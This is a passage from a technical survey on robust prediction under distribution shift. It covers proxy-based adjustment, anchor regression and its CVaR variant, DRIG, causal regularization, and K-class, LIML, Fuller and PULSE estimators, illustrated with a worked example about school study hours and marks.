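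Prashant and colleagues expect $\eta$ to approach 1 when there are many covariates that each add information about the group. This is plausible, but such covariates also reduce the need for the method. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that if $X$ determines the group, the right prediction does not change.

The method's gains on American census data vary. In three tasks with a proxy, a minority group's share rose from 5% to 95%. For employment, with disability as the hidden group, the method's accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training and 70.2% for the best rival. For commuting time, with a synthetic proxy, its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training and 56.2% for the best rival. The rivals included the method of Tsai and colleagues, but that method received random noise in place of a variable it requires, so the comparison is weak evidence of how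 it performs with suitable data.

### Proxies that confuse some groups

The methods so far need a proxy that distinguishes all the groups. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Confounder values that produce the same proxy distribution are treated as one class, and the method then needs only enough training domains that mix these classes in different proportions. The bridge function may not be unique, but under the paper's conditions every bridge function that fits the training domains gives the same prediction in the new domain.

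Suppose some keen pupils love the subject while others need the grade, and both groups answer the questionnaire alike. Treating them as one class is harmless if they pass at the same rate. If their rates differ and the new school has a different mix, the analyst cannot detect the change from the questionnaire. Rahiminasab and colleagues therefore require that the differences relevant to the outcome lie between classes, a condition the analyst cannot test directly.

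Their algorithm chooses which individuals to obtain proxy measurements for and uses a few outcomes from the new setting. In a simulation with a continuous proxy, its mean squared error under the largest shift was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for the method of Tsai and colleagues and 0.73 for a model fitted to a few outcomes from the new setting. Under the smallest shift, the fitted model did slightly better. In this simulation, the proxy could not distinguish some confounder values that had different outcomes, so the new outcomes probably account for part of the algorithm's advantage.

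All these methods can predict from $X$ alone once they have adapted. They differ in the data they need beforehand.

| Method | Training data | Data from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with recorded groups | $X, Y, U$ | $X$ |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | $X, Y, W, C$ | $X$ |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | $X, Y, W, C$ | $X, W, C$ |
| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | $X, Y, W$ from each | $X, W$ |
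| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | $X, Y, W$ | $X$ |
| Prashant and colleagues, several sources | $X$ from each, $Y$ from one | $X$ |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | $X, Y, W$ from several domains | $X$, some $W$, a few $Y$ |

### Noisy proxies in linear models

An analyst may have no data from the new setting. For linear models, Oberst and colleagues handle this case by using proxies in training to limit the worst-case risk. The resulting predictor needs only $X$ as input.

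In the school example without $A$, the hidden variable that may shift is interest, whose mean square is 1 in training. Suppose the analyst wants protection as long as this mean square is at most $1 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 4$, this covers a rise of 2 in average interest with unchanged spread. If interest were observed, the analyst could use anchor regression with interest as the anchor, which minimises the training risk plus $\lambda$ times the mean square of the part of the error that interest predicts. For a slope $b$, this part is $(3-b)H$, so the penalty is $\lambda(3-b)^2$.

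A single proxy $W = H + \varepsilon_W$ makes the penalty too weak. If $\rho$ is the share of the proxy's variance due to interest, the penalty shrinks to $\lambda\rho(3-b)^2$, and the predictor is protected only up to a mean square interest of $1 + \lambda\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 4$, the predictor is minimax for rises in interest of up to 1.41 instead of 2. An analyst who knew $\rho$ could compensate with a larger $\lambda$, but the training data do not generally determine $\rho$. One proxy is still enough to protect against unlimited shifts, because the slope approaches 3 as $\lambda$ grows, however noisy the proxy is.

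The analyst can recover the full penalty by using two proxies with independent errors. The analyst multiplies the prediction error's covariances with the two proxies, then divides by the covariance between the proxies. Measurement noise affects none of these covariances, so the result is $(3-b)^2$, the same as if interest had been observed.

| Fit with $\lambda = 4$, $\rho = 0.5$ | Slope | Risk without shift | Risk when interest rises by 2 |
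|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coefficient | 1 | 5.00 | 21.00 |
| Least squares | 2 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| One proxy | 2.5 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| Two proxies | 2.67 | 3.89 | 4.33 |

The proxies' errors must be independent. If pupils fill in both questionnaires on the same day and their mood affects both, the covariance between the proxies is too large and the penalty is again too weak. When several hidden variables can shift, each proxy must also respond to all of them. If one questionnaire measures interest and the other measures parental support, the two count as a single proxy with two parts.

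Noise in a proxy can also make a descendant of the outcome look safer than it is. Oberst and colleagues simulated some covariates that were causes of the outcome and others that were effects of it, with a separate hidden variable shifting each group. The proxies were less accurate measures of the hidden variable that shifted the effects. The method with one proxy therefore gave the effects more weight, while the method with two proxies relied more on the causes.

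An analyst who expects a particular shift can optimize the predictor for it instead of guarding against all shifts up to a certain size. This requires the expected mean and covariance of a proxy in the new setting. If the analyst expects interest to rise by $t$ and its spread to stay the same, using two proxies gives the prediction $2X + t$, with risk 3. With one proxy and $\rho = 0.5$, the correction is only $0.5t$ instead of $t$, and the risk is $3 + 0.25t^2$.

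Oberst and colleagues tested these methods on hourly air pollution data from five Chinese cities. They trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, using temperature as a proxy that was available only in training. In 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season, cross-validation selected no penalty, which leaves ordinary least squares. In the other nine, the average mean squared error fell from 0.537 with least squares to 0.531 with the penalty, and to 0.525 with the version aimed at the test season's temperatures. That version had a lower error than least squares in eight of the nine combinations and an error 0.001 higher in the other.

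## Anchor regression: robustness to shifts of limited size

In the example with two kinds of school, the least-squares slope of 1.67 predicts better after small changes to the timetable, while the structural slope of 1 predicts better after large ones. Anchor regression gives the slopes in between. It requires an anchor, which is an observed variable that has no causes inside the system and that produced differences in the training data. The type of school can serve as the anchor here. The analyst needs the anchor only for training, because the resulting predictor uses only the covariates.

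### The objective

For a coefficient vector $b$, write the residual as $r = Y - b^\top X$, and let $P_A r$ be its best linear prediction from the anchor. Anchor regression minimises

$$E[(r - P_A r)^2] + \gamma\,E[(P_A r)^2].$$

If the anchor is a grouping, such as schools, $P_A r$ contains the average residual of each group. The second term is large when the model systematically overpredicts in some schools and underpredicts in others. The anchor penalty $\gamma$ determines how much weight these errors get.

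At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. At $\gamma = 0$ differences between groups don't count, so the method is least squares after regressing out $A$, which gave the slope of 2 earlier. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method minimizes the part of the residual explained by the anchor and becomes two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variables estimator, whose slope here is 1.

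The computation needs only ordinary regression software. The analyst splits every variable into the part that the anchor explains and the rest, multiplies the first part by $\sqrt\gamma$, adds the parts back together and runs least squares. In the example, average hours and average marks are both one above their overall means in half the schools and one below in the others. With $\gamma = 5$, the transformation moves these averages to $\pm 2.24$ and leaves the differences within each school unchanged. The transformed hours have variance 7 and covariance 9 with the transformed marks, so the slope is $9/7$, or 1.29.

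Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificial interventional data. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals that software reports for these data are not valid. If there are more covariates than observations, the analyst can run the Lasso on the transformed data. Econometricians call this family of estimators K-class estimators, which the next section covers.

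### Why the objective equals a worst-case risk

The guarantee assumes that all equations are linear. Let $LA$ be what the anchor adds to the equations of the covariates, the outcome and the hidden variables in training, and let $v$ be what a new setting adds in its place. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that, for every $b$, the anchor objective equals the largest risk over all shifts $v$ with

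$$vv^\top \preceq \gamma\,L\,E[AA^\top]\,L^\top.$$

The inequality limits the squared shift along every direction to at most $\gamma$ times the mean squared shift in the training data. The permitted shifts therefore point only in directions that the anchor moved the training data, and they can be up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large.

Because the system is linear, the residual is $w^\top(\varepsilon + LA)$ in training and $w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$ in the new setting. Here $\varepsilon$ contains the noise terms, and the vector $w$ depends on $b$ and the structural coefficients but not on the shift. The noise has mean zero and is independent of $v$, so the product of the two averages to zero, and the risk in the new setting is

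$$E[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (w^\top v)^2.$$

The constraint on $v$ limits the second term to at most $\gamma E[(w^\top LA)^2]$, and one of the permitted shifts reaches this value. The term $w^\top LA$ is the part of the training residual that the anchor explains, and $w^\top\varepsilon$ is the rest. The worst-case risk is therefore the anchor objective, which the analyst can estimate from training data without knowing $w$, $L$ or any structural coefficient. The risk formula of Kostin and colleagues requires the user to supply a matrix that limits the shifts, whereas here the anchor determines the shape of that matrix and the user chooses only its scale.

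Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows that the noise only needs to be uncorrelated with the anchor, not independent of it, so marks can vary more in some schools than in others. The guarantee then refers to the average noise level, so a school with unusually variable marks can still have a risk above the bound even if its shift lies within the permitted set.

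### The school example at γ = 5

In the example, the residual of a slope $b$ is

$$(1-b)A + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor explains the first term, so the objective is $(1-b)^2(2+\gamma) + 4(1-b) + 5$, which is smallest at $b = 1 + 2/(2+\gamma)$. The table gives the risk of four of these slopes when a new school adds $t$ hours.

| $\gamma$ | Slope | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2.24$ | $t = 5$ |
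|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after removing $A$) | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| ∞ (structural) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With $\gamma = 5$, anchor regression protects against shifts with $t^2 \le 5$, or up to 2.24 hours. Over this range, the slope of 1.29 has a worst-case risk of 4.43, the lowest of any slope, compared with 5 for the structural coefficient and 5.44 for least squares. Least squares is still more accurate than the 1.29 slope for shifts below 1.48 hours, and the structural coefficient is more accurate for shifts above 3.46 hours, well outside the protected range.

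### Anchors that affect the confounder or the outcome

An instrument must affect the outcome only through the covariates. Anchor regression does not need this restriction, because its proof does not depend on which equations the anchor enters. If the anchor shifted the hidden confounder or the outcome in training, the guarantee covers new shifts in that variable.

Suppose half the schools attract keener pupils and the timetable is the same everywhere, so that $H = A + \varepsilon_H$ and $X = H + \varepsilon_X$. The anchor part of the residual is now $(3-b)A$, and the best slope is $3 - 2/(2+\gamma)$, which is 2.71 at $\gamma = 5$. If interest at a new school differs from the average by up to 2.24, this slope has a worst-case risk of 4.43, compared with 25 for the structural coefficient. As $\gamma$ grows, the best slope approaches 3, the constant-risk slope from the previous section.

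The analyst can no longer read the limit as a causal effect. A limit of 3 could mean that an extra hour adds three marks and the anchor is an instrument, or that an extra hour adds one mark and the anchor acts through interest. The prediction guarantee holds in both cases, as long as the new setting differs from the training data in the same way as the training schools differed from each other.

If the anchor acts on the outcome, a descendant can become the most useful covariate. Take the model with university offers and no confounder, and let half the schools set an easier exam:

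$$Y = X + A + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad D = Y + \varepsilon_D.$$

The structural coefficients are 1 for hours and 0 for offers. Predicting with them has risk $1 + t^2$ when the exam shifts marks by $t$, because hours carry no information about the exam. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives coefficients of 0.14 for hours and 0.86 for offers, with risk $0.76 + 0.02t^2$. As $\gamma \to \infty$, the coefficients tend to 0 and 1. Offers follow marks, so when the exam becomes easier, a prediction based on offers rises as much as the marks do. The guarantee does not cover changes in how universities make offers, because the anchor never produced such changes.

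With hours as the only covariate, no slope could reduce the anchor's part of the residual, and even the lowest possible worst-case risk would grow in proportion to $\gamma$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' projectability condition requires that some coefficient vector remove the anchor's part entirely. An analyst can test this condition on the training data. It holds, for example, when there are no more anchor variables than covariates and the covariance matrix between the two has full rank.

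Adding anchors protects the predictor against shifts in more directions, but guarding against a shift that will never recur makes it needlessly cautious. An anchor can also move two variables only in a fixed ratio. If longer school hours always came with proportionally keener pupils, the guarantee would cover changes in both at that ratio but not a change in hours alone. A later section deals with shifts in other directions.

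### Anchor stability

Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the coefficients anchor stable if they are the same for every value of $\gamma$. If the coefficients at $\gamma = 0$ match those in the limit $\gamma \to \infty$, they are also the same at every value in between, so comparing these two is enough. In the school example, the slope is 2 at $\gamma = 0$ and 1 in the limit, so it is not anchor stable. If interest had no effect on marks, both slopes would be 1.

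Under the projectability condition, a stable coefficient vector has the same risk for every shift in the anchor's directions, however large, and a regression on the shifted data would return the same coefficients. Interpreting the coefficients causally also requires that the graph has no cycles, that some anchor variable acts directly on each covariate, and that the effects along different paths do not cancel exactly. Anchor stability then implies that the coefficients are total causal effects and that no hidden confounder links the covariates to the outcome. The analyst does not have to know in advance whether the anchor is an instrument.

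The condition on cancelling paths can matter. Suppose the schools with longer hours also have better teachers, who add one mark, so that $Y = X + 2H + A + \varepsilon_Y$ with $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$. An extra hour still adds only one mark, and interest still confounds the relation, but the slope is 2 for every $\gamma$ because the bias from better teaching happens to equal the bias from interest. The risk of this slope is 3 at any size of shift, as long as longer hours come with better teaching in the same proportion.

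Even without anchor stability, two studies have the same limit for large $\gamma$ if their shifts point in the same directions, their structural coefficients are equal, and their noise covariances differ at most by a constant factor. If a second study covered schools whose hours were five above or below the average, its least-squares slope would be 1.07 instead of 1.67, but the limit would be 1 in both.

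Rothenhäusler and colleagues used a weak form of anchor stability to look for replicable associations between genes in 13 human tissues. For each gene, they ranked the other genes by the smallest absolute coefficient over $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. More of the top 20 associations reappeared in other tissues than when they ranked genes by their Lasso coefficients. Predictions transferred less well. On average, a Lasso fitted in one tissue had an $R^2$ of 0.37 on other samples from that tissue but a slightly negative $R^2$ in other tissues, where it did worse than predicting the mean.

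### Choosing the penalty

An analyst who knows the largest plausible shift can divide it by the typical training shift and set $\gamma$ to the square of the result. For example, protecting against shifts twice as large as those in training requires $\gamma = 4$.

A second interpretation needs no causal model. If $X$, $Y$ and $A$ are jointly normal, the anchor objective is a quantile of the mean squared error given the anchor. This is because the average residual given the anchor is normal with mean zero, so its square follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and the residual variance is the same at every value of the anchor. Setting $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95% quantile, $\gamma = 5$ minimises roughly the 97.5% quantile, and least squares minimises the 68% quantile. If required hours varied normally between schools with variance 1, the slope of 1.29 would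 have a risk below 4.43 in about 97.5% of schools.

For real data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against reading $\gamma$ off this formula, because the relation is more complicated when the distributions are not normal. They recommend cross-validation in which each level of the anchor, such as a school, is entirely in the training part or the test part. The analyst picks a quantile, say 90%, computes the error for each held-out school, and chooses the $\gamma$ that minimizes that quantile of the errors. In their bicycle-rental data, which a later section covers, this quantile was lowest at a $\gamma$ of about 2. The procedure assumes that future schools will differ from the training schools about as much as those differ from one another. If the coming shift is larger than any in the data, the penalty chosen this way will be too small.

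Small groups weaken the penalty because each group's average residual contains sampling noise. In a group with $n$ members, this noise adds the residual variance divided by $n$ to the expected square of the average. Part of the penalty then falls on ordinary variance, which the first term already includes. With many schools of ten pupils each, a nominal $\gamma$ of 5 is effectively 3.6. Londschien notes that, for groups of equal size, the effective penalty cannot exceed the group size, however large $\gamma$ is. When group sizes differ widely, Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise giving each group equal weight, because a few large groups can otherwise dominate the penalty.

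### Rare shifts and other kinds of outcome

Anchor regression averages the squared mean residual over all groups, so a large shift in a few of them has little influence. Londschien gives an example with two covariates that share hidden confounders with the outcome but do not affect it. In 90% of the training data the first covariate shifts by one unit up or down, and in the other 10% the second covariate shifts by three. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both covariates. To cover the rare shift of three, anchor regression needs $\gamma = 10$, but it then also guards against a shift of three in the first covariate, which never occurs.

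CVaR anchor regression replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of groups. With $\alpha = 1$, it is ordinary anchor regression. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but for a different set of shifts. This set contains every shift that anchor regression would cover under some reweighting of the training data that multiplies no group's weight by more than $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest group, the set is $\sqrt\gamma$ times the smallest convex region that contains every training shift and its mirror image. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the example's set is a diamond that reaches one unit along the first axis and three along the second.

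| Method | Risk in the common group | Risk in the rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coefficients | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.45 | 2.45 |

CVaR anchor regression has lower risk than anchor regression with $\gamma = 10$ in both groups. No other value of $\gamma$ brings ordinary anchor regression's risk in the rare group below 2.69.

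CVaR anchor regression reweights only the squared mean residuals. A more familiar approach directly minimises the risk in the worst group. That risk includes the noise, so a group whose outcomes are hard to predict gets more weight even if nothing has shifted there.

The advantage of CVaR anchor regression depends on the distribution of the shifts. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, or any other centred distribution with elliptical contours, the tail average is a fixed multiple of the ordinary average. CVaR anchor regression is then ordinary anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$, and its estimates vary more from sample to sample. In Londschien's simulations of three models with other shift distributions or a misspecified outcome equation, a smaller $\alpha$ reduced the typical test risk with at least 1,000 observations.

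Londschien also trained models on six million New York taxi trips from July 2019, with pickup zones as the anchor, and tested their fare predictions on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network, reducing $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together lowered the average risk in the worst tenth of zones at a similar mean risk. The comparison matches models by their mean risk in the April data, so it does not show that a user could have picked the better settings in July.

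Squared error is unsuitable for some outcomes, such as grades from A to E or survival times cut off when a study ends. Distributional anchor regression (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022) handles these ordered and censored outcomes by replacing the residual with a score residual. The score residual measures how an observation's log-likelihood would change if the prediction shifted slightly. Londschien suggests that the tail average could be applied to this penalty too.

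### Changes in spread

When the anchor is group membership, the penalty in anchor regression uses only differences between group averages. Suppose every school has the same average hours, but half hold a lottery that adds or removes hours at random, with variance 4. Average residuals are then zero in both kinds of school, whatever the slope, so the penalty vanishes and anchor regression returns the least-squares slope of 1.5 for every $\gamma$.

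The data still contain information about the structural slope. In a school whose lottery has variance $s^2$, the risk of a slope $b$ is $(1-b)^2(2+s^2) + 4(1-b) + 5$, and its gradient, the rate at which it changes with $b$, is

$$-2(1-b)(2+s^2) - 4.$$

The gradient is the same in both kinds of school only at $b = 1$. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proposes DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), whose penalty derives from this condition. As in anchor regression, the size of the penalty determines the strength of the interventions covered, and the differences between training environments determine their directions. If the environments differ in variance at all, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression. As the penalty goes to infinity, DRIG converges to the causal predictor only under more restrictive assumptions.

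DRIG requires a linear structural model and one environment without interventions. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. Its method extends earlier work on causal regularization and compares two environments through their second moments, the average squares and products of all variables. It minimises the average risk of the two environments plus $\gamma/2$ times a penalty for departing from the coefficients at which the difference between the two risks is stationary. The solution approaches these coefficients as $\gamma$ grows. With one covariate, the limit is the change in the mean product of covariate and outcome divided by the change in the mean square of the covariate. The lottery raises both the mean product of hours and marks and the mean square of hours by 4, so the limiting slope is $4/4 = 1$.

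With several covariates, one environment may vary more in hours and the other more in university offers. The matrix of differences then has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and Berarducci and colleagues replace the eigenvalues with their absolute values so that the penalty can't become negative. The objective equals the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments do not exceed the training average plus $\gamma/2$ times this adjusted difference. The proof needs no causal model, because the risk of a linear predictor depends only on second moments. But without one, a user can't easily tell which real changes would stay within that limit. In the lottery example, where the model is known, this set of distributions includes lotteries with variance up to $2 + 2\gamma$.

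The limit need not be causal here either. In one of Berarducci and colleagues' simulations, where the second environment also shifts the outcome, the limiting coefficients are 0.44 and −0.92, while the causal ones are 1 and 0. The limit is causal if the average product of each covariate with the causal residual is the same in both environments and the environments differ enough in every direction. This holds in the lottery example despite the confounding, because the lottery is independent of interest.

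When the outcome itself does not shift, the method can recover causal coefficients that anchor regression misses. Berarducci and colleagues simulated a cause and an effect of the outcome in two environments, one that shifted the cause and one that shifted the effect. Their estimates approached the causal coefficients as $\gamma$ grew, but anchor regression's did not. With the two environments as the anchor, anchor regression's penalty only requires the average residual to be the same in both, and this single equation cannot determine two coefficients.

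They also tested the method on the activity of ten genes in human retinal cells, predicting one gene from the other nine. The training data were 11,485 unperturbed cells and 1,120 cells in which experimenters had intervened on one of four predictor genes. In about 75% of the 417 other interventional environments, least squares had a lower error than causal regularization, usually by a small margin. Where causal regularization had the lower error, the margins were larger. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, least squares had the lower error in 23% of the test environments. Berarducci and colleagues attribute this reversal to the larger sampling error of least squares in small samples, so the result is weak evidence that causal regularization protects against shifts.

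The way they chose $\gamma$ may have contributed to the poor result in the full sample. Their cross-validation minimises the penalty on held-out data instead of the prediction error, so it favours stability regardless of how much accuracy is lost. In two of their simulations it selected the largest candidate value. In addition, only 198 of the 417 test environments lay within the set that the guarantee covered, according to their approximate classification.

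## Instrumental-variable and K-class estimators as robust predictors

Econometricians have long used instruments to estimate causal effects when a hidden confounder biases least squares. One family of their estimators, the K-class, contains anchor regression, so its members also have a worst-case guarantee as predictors.

### Instruments and two-stage least squares

An instrument must satisfy three conditions. It must be related to the covariate (relevance), it must affect the outcome only through the covariate (exclusion), and it must be independent of the hidden confounder. In the example with two kinds of school,

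$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

the type of school $A$ meets all three, because it directly changes only the hours of study.

Two-stage least squares first regresses hours on $A$. The predicted hours are one above or one below the average, and they are unrelated to interest because $A$ is unrelated to interest. The second stage regresses marks on these predicted hours. Average marks and average hours both differ by two between the two kinds of school, so the slope is 1. With several covariates, the method needs at least as many instruments as confounded covariates. The model is just-identified if the numbers are equal and over-identified if there are more instruments.

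The method can be very imprecise in small samples. Pupils at the two kinds of school will differ a little in interest by chance, and the estimate divides the resulting difference in marks by the difference in hours. With 100 pupils, the standard error is about 0.22 here. If the type of school changed hours by only a tenth as much, it would be what econometricians call a weak instrument, and the standard error would be about 2.2. Least squares would then have a bias of about 1 and a standard error of 0.12.

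### The K-class and its link to anchor regression

K-class estimators, which Henri Theil introduced in 1958, combine the two methods. With the residual $r$ and its anchor part $P_A r$ defined as before, they minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,E[r^2] + \kappa\,E[(P_A r)^2].$$

Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives least squares and $\kappa = 1$ gives two-stage least squares. To see the link to anchor regression, split $E[r^2]$ into $E[(r - P_A r)^2] + E[(P_A r)^2]$. The objective becomes

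$$(1-\kappa)\,E[(r - P_A r)^2] + E[(P_A r)^2].$$

For $\kappa$ below 1, dividing by $1-\kappa$ gives the anchor objective with

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}.$$

So $\kappa = 0.8$ corresponds to $\gamma = 5$ and the earlier slope of 1.29. When $\kappa$ is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on $\gamma$, which rises from 10 to 100 as $\kappa$ goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

Jakobsen and Peters (2022), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, extend the anchor guarantee to predictors that include exogenous variables, which are variables with no causes inside the system. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes a linear system, which may contain feedback loops that settle down. The noise terms must have mean zero and finite variance, and must be independent of each other and of the exogenous variables $A$. The analyst must fix $\kappa$ in advance, with $0 \le \kappa < 1$.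 Among all linear predictors that use the chosen variables, the K-class coefficients then have the smallest worst-case risk over all interventions that replace $A$ by some $v$ with

$$E[vv^\top] \preceq \frac{1}{1-\kappa}\,E[AA^\top],$$

where $v$ is uncorrelated with the noise. The estimates converge to these coefficients as the sample grows.

Suppose that pupils also receive private tuition $T$, as in an earlier example:

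$$X = A + T + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + T + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

With both $X$ and $T$ as predictors and $\kappa = 0.8$, the coefficients are 1.29 for study and 0.71 for tuition, while both structural coefficients are 1. The two errors again cancel when tuition changes, so the risk stays the same. If all schools had the same timetable, there would be no instrument, and two-stage least squares would have no unique solution. For every $\kappa$ below 1, the K-class coefficients would then equal the earlier least-squares values of 2 and 0, and Theorem 2.1 would still hold.

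### LIML and Fuller estimators

Limited information maximum likelihood (LIML) is a K-class estimator that calculates $\kappa$ from the sample, and its $\kappa$ is never below 1. When $\kappa$ exceeds 1, the objective puts negative weight on the prediction error, and $1/(1-\kappa)$ no longer describes any set of interventions. Fuller estimators subtract $a/(n-q)$ from LIML's $\kappa$, where $n$ is the sample size, $q$ is the number of exogenous variables and $a$ is a constant such as 1 or 4. The resulting $\kappa$ is often slightly below 1, but Theorem 2.1 does not cover it because it depends on the sample. With valid instruments, both values of $\kappa$ approach 1 as the sample grows, and the estimates approach the structural coefficients.

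Fuller corrected LIML because it produces extreme estimates so often that it has no finite mean or variance. Two-stage least squares has finite moments only up to the number of surplus instruments, so its variance is infinite when there are fewer than two. The risk contains the squared coefficient error, so whenever the variance is infinite, the average risk over training samples is infinite too, even if nothing shifts. Qu and Kwon (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation*, add that LIML and Fuller estimators can converge to the wrong coefficients when the noise variance is not constant.

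### PULSE

Jakobsen and Peters propose another way to choose $\kappa$ from the data, the p-uncorrelated least squares estimator (PULSE). It works as follows.

1. For each candidate coefficient vector, compute the share of the mean squared residual that the instruments explain, and multiply it by the sample size.
2. Accept the candidate if this statistic is at most the critical value of a test for zero correlation. At the 5% level, the critical value is 3.84 with one instrument.
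3. Among the accepted candidates, choose the one with the smallest squared prediction error on the training data.

The accepted set can be non-convex because the statistic is a ratio of two quadratic functions. Suppose there are 100 pupils and the two kinds of school differ by only half an hour. If the sample moments equal their true values, the test rejects slopes between 2.5 and 8.7 and accepts all others. The optimization problem is therefore not convex, and a standard solver could get stuck.

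Jakobsen and Peters prove that the solution is still a K-class estimate. As $\kappa$ increases from 0 towards 1, the training error rises and the test statistic falls. The algorithm therefore searches for the smallest $\kappa$ whose estimate passes the test. It raises $\kappa$ until the estimate passes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary.

The table shows the result for the original example, again assuming that sample moments equal their true values.

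| Pupils | PULSE slope | $\kappa$ | $\gamma$ | Largest shift covered (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.67 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 44 | 6.7 |

The last column applies Theorem 2.1 as if the analyst had fixed $\kappa$ at the value shown. The level of protection grows with the amount of data and does not depend on the future shift. An analyst who can bound the shift would do better to set $\kappa$ from that bound.

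In an over-identified model, the test may reject every coefficient vector. The search fails whenever the test rejects two-stage least squares, even if another vector would pass. The algorithm then warns the user, because an instrument may be invalid or the true relation nonlinear, and it can fall back on another estimator such as Fuller's. It also gives a warning when it accepts least squares, because the instruments may be too weak to reveal the confounding. With valid instruments and a consistent fallback, the procedure converges to the structural coefficients.

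### Simulations with weak instruments

Jakobsen and Peters simulated a single covariate with structural coefficient 1, and varied four quantities:

- the number of instruments, from 1 to 30
- the share of the covariate's variance that the instruments explain, from 0.01% to 30%
- the correlation between the noise in the covariate and the noise in the outcome, from 0.1 to 0.9, which measures the strength of confounding
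- the sample size, which was 50, 100 or 150

They ran 15,000 repetitions and compared the estimators by the mean squared error of the coefficient. For a predictor, this error is also the average rate at which the risk grows with $t^2$.

PULSE often had a lower error than two-stage least squares and the Fuller estimators when the noise correlation was at most 0.2 and the instruments were weak, meaning that the average first-stage F-statistic was below 10, a common rule of thumb. With the weakest instruments, PULSE also did better under somewhat stronger confounding. It was generally more biased than the other estimators but varied much less.

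In the settings with weak instruments and little confounding, however, ordinary least squares was better still, because its bias is small compared with the standard error of two-stage least squares. In a rough calculation with 100 observations, instruments that explain 1% of the covariate's variance and a noise correlation of 0.1, least squares has a bias of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1, while the usual formula gives two-stage least squares a standard error of about 1. When confounding was strong, PULSE had lower bias and lower mean squared error than least squares, and its advantage grew with the strength of the instruments.

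### Three economic data sets

Jakobsen and Peters also reanalysed three well-known studies. To estimate the effect of schooling on wages, Angrist and Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument, and Card used proximity to a college. In every model from these two studies, the test accepted the least-squares estimate, so PULSE returned it. Jakobsen and Peters note that this may mean either that confounding is weak or that the test has too little power.

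The third study, by Acemoglu and his co-authors, covers 64 countries. It estimates how protection against expropriation affects the logarithm of GDP per capita, with the death rates of early European settlers as the instrument.

| Model | Least squares | PULSE | Fuller ($a = 4$) | Two-stage least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Without Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
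| Without Africa | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| With continent indicators | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

In the last model, the test accepts least squares even though the two-stage least-squares estimate is more than twice the least-squares estimate, so accepting least squares is poor evidence that there is no confounding.

For the first row, the published coefficients and the formula for Fuller's $\kappa$ imply a penalty $\gamma$ of about 15.5 for the Fuller estimate and 2.8 for PULSE. If used as fixed penalties, these values would cover shifts in the instrument about 3.9 and 1.7 times as large as those in the data.

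Jakobsen and Peters then held out the countries with the most extreme settler mortality and predicted their GDP. PULSE and Fuller tended to have lower errors than least squares or two-stage least squares, but the result depended on how many countries they held out. The dataset has 64 countries, so this is only modest support for the theorem.

### Invalid instruments

Suppose again that schools with longer hours have better teachers, who now add only half a mark:

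$$Y = X + 2H + 0.5A + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The type of school now violates exclusion, and two-stage least squares gives a slope of 1.5. The bias equals the instrument's direct effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the covariate, so the same direct effect causes a larger bias when the instrument is weak. If the type of school changed hours by 0.1 instead of 1, the bias would be 5.

The prediction guarantee still holds, as it does for any anchor that affects the outcome. If a new school differs from the average by $t$ hours and has correspondingly better or worse teachers, the slope of 1.5 has risk 3.5 for every $t$, while the structural slope has risk $5 + 0.25t^2$. If a school instead adds $t$ hours without changing its teachers, the slope of 1.5 has risk $3.5 + 0.25t^2$ and the structural slope has risk 5. In that case, the slope from the invalid instrument predicts worse than the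 structural slope once the change exceeds 2.45 hours.

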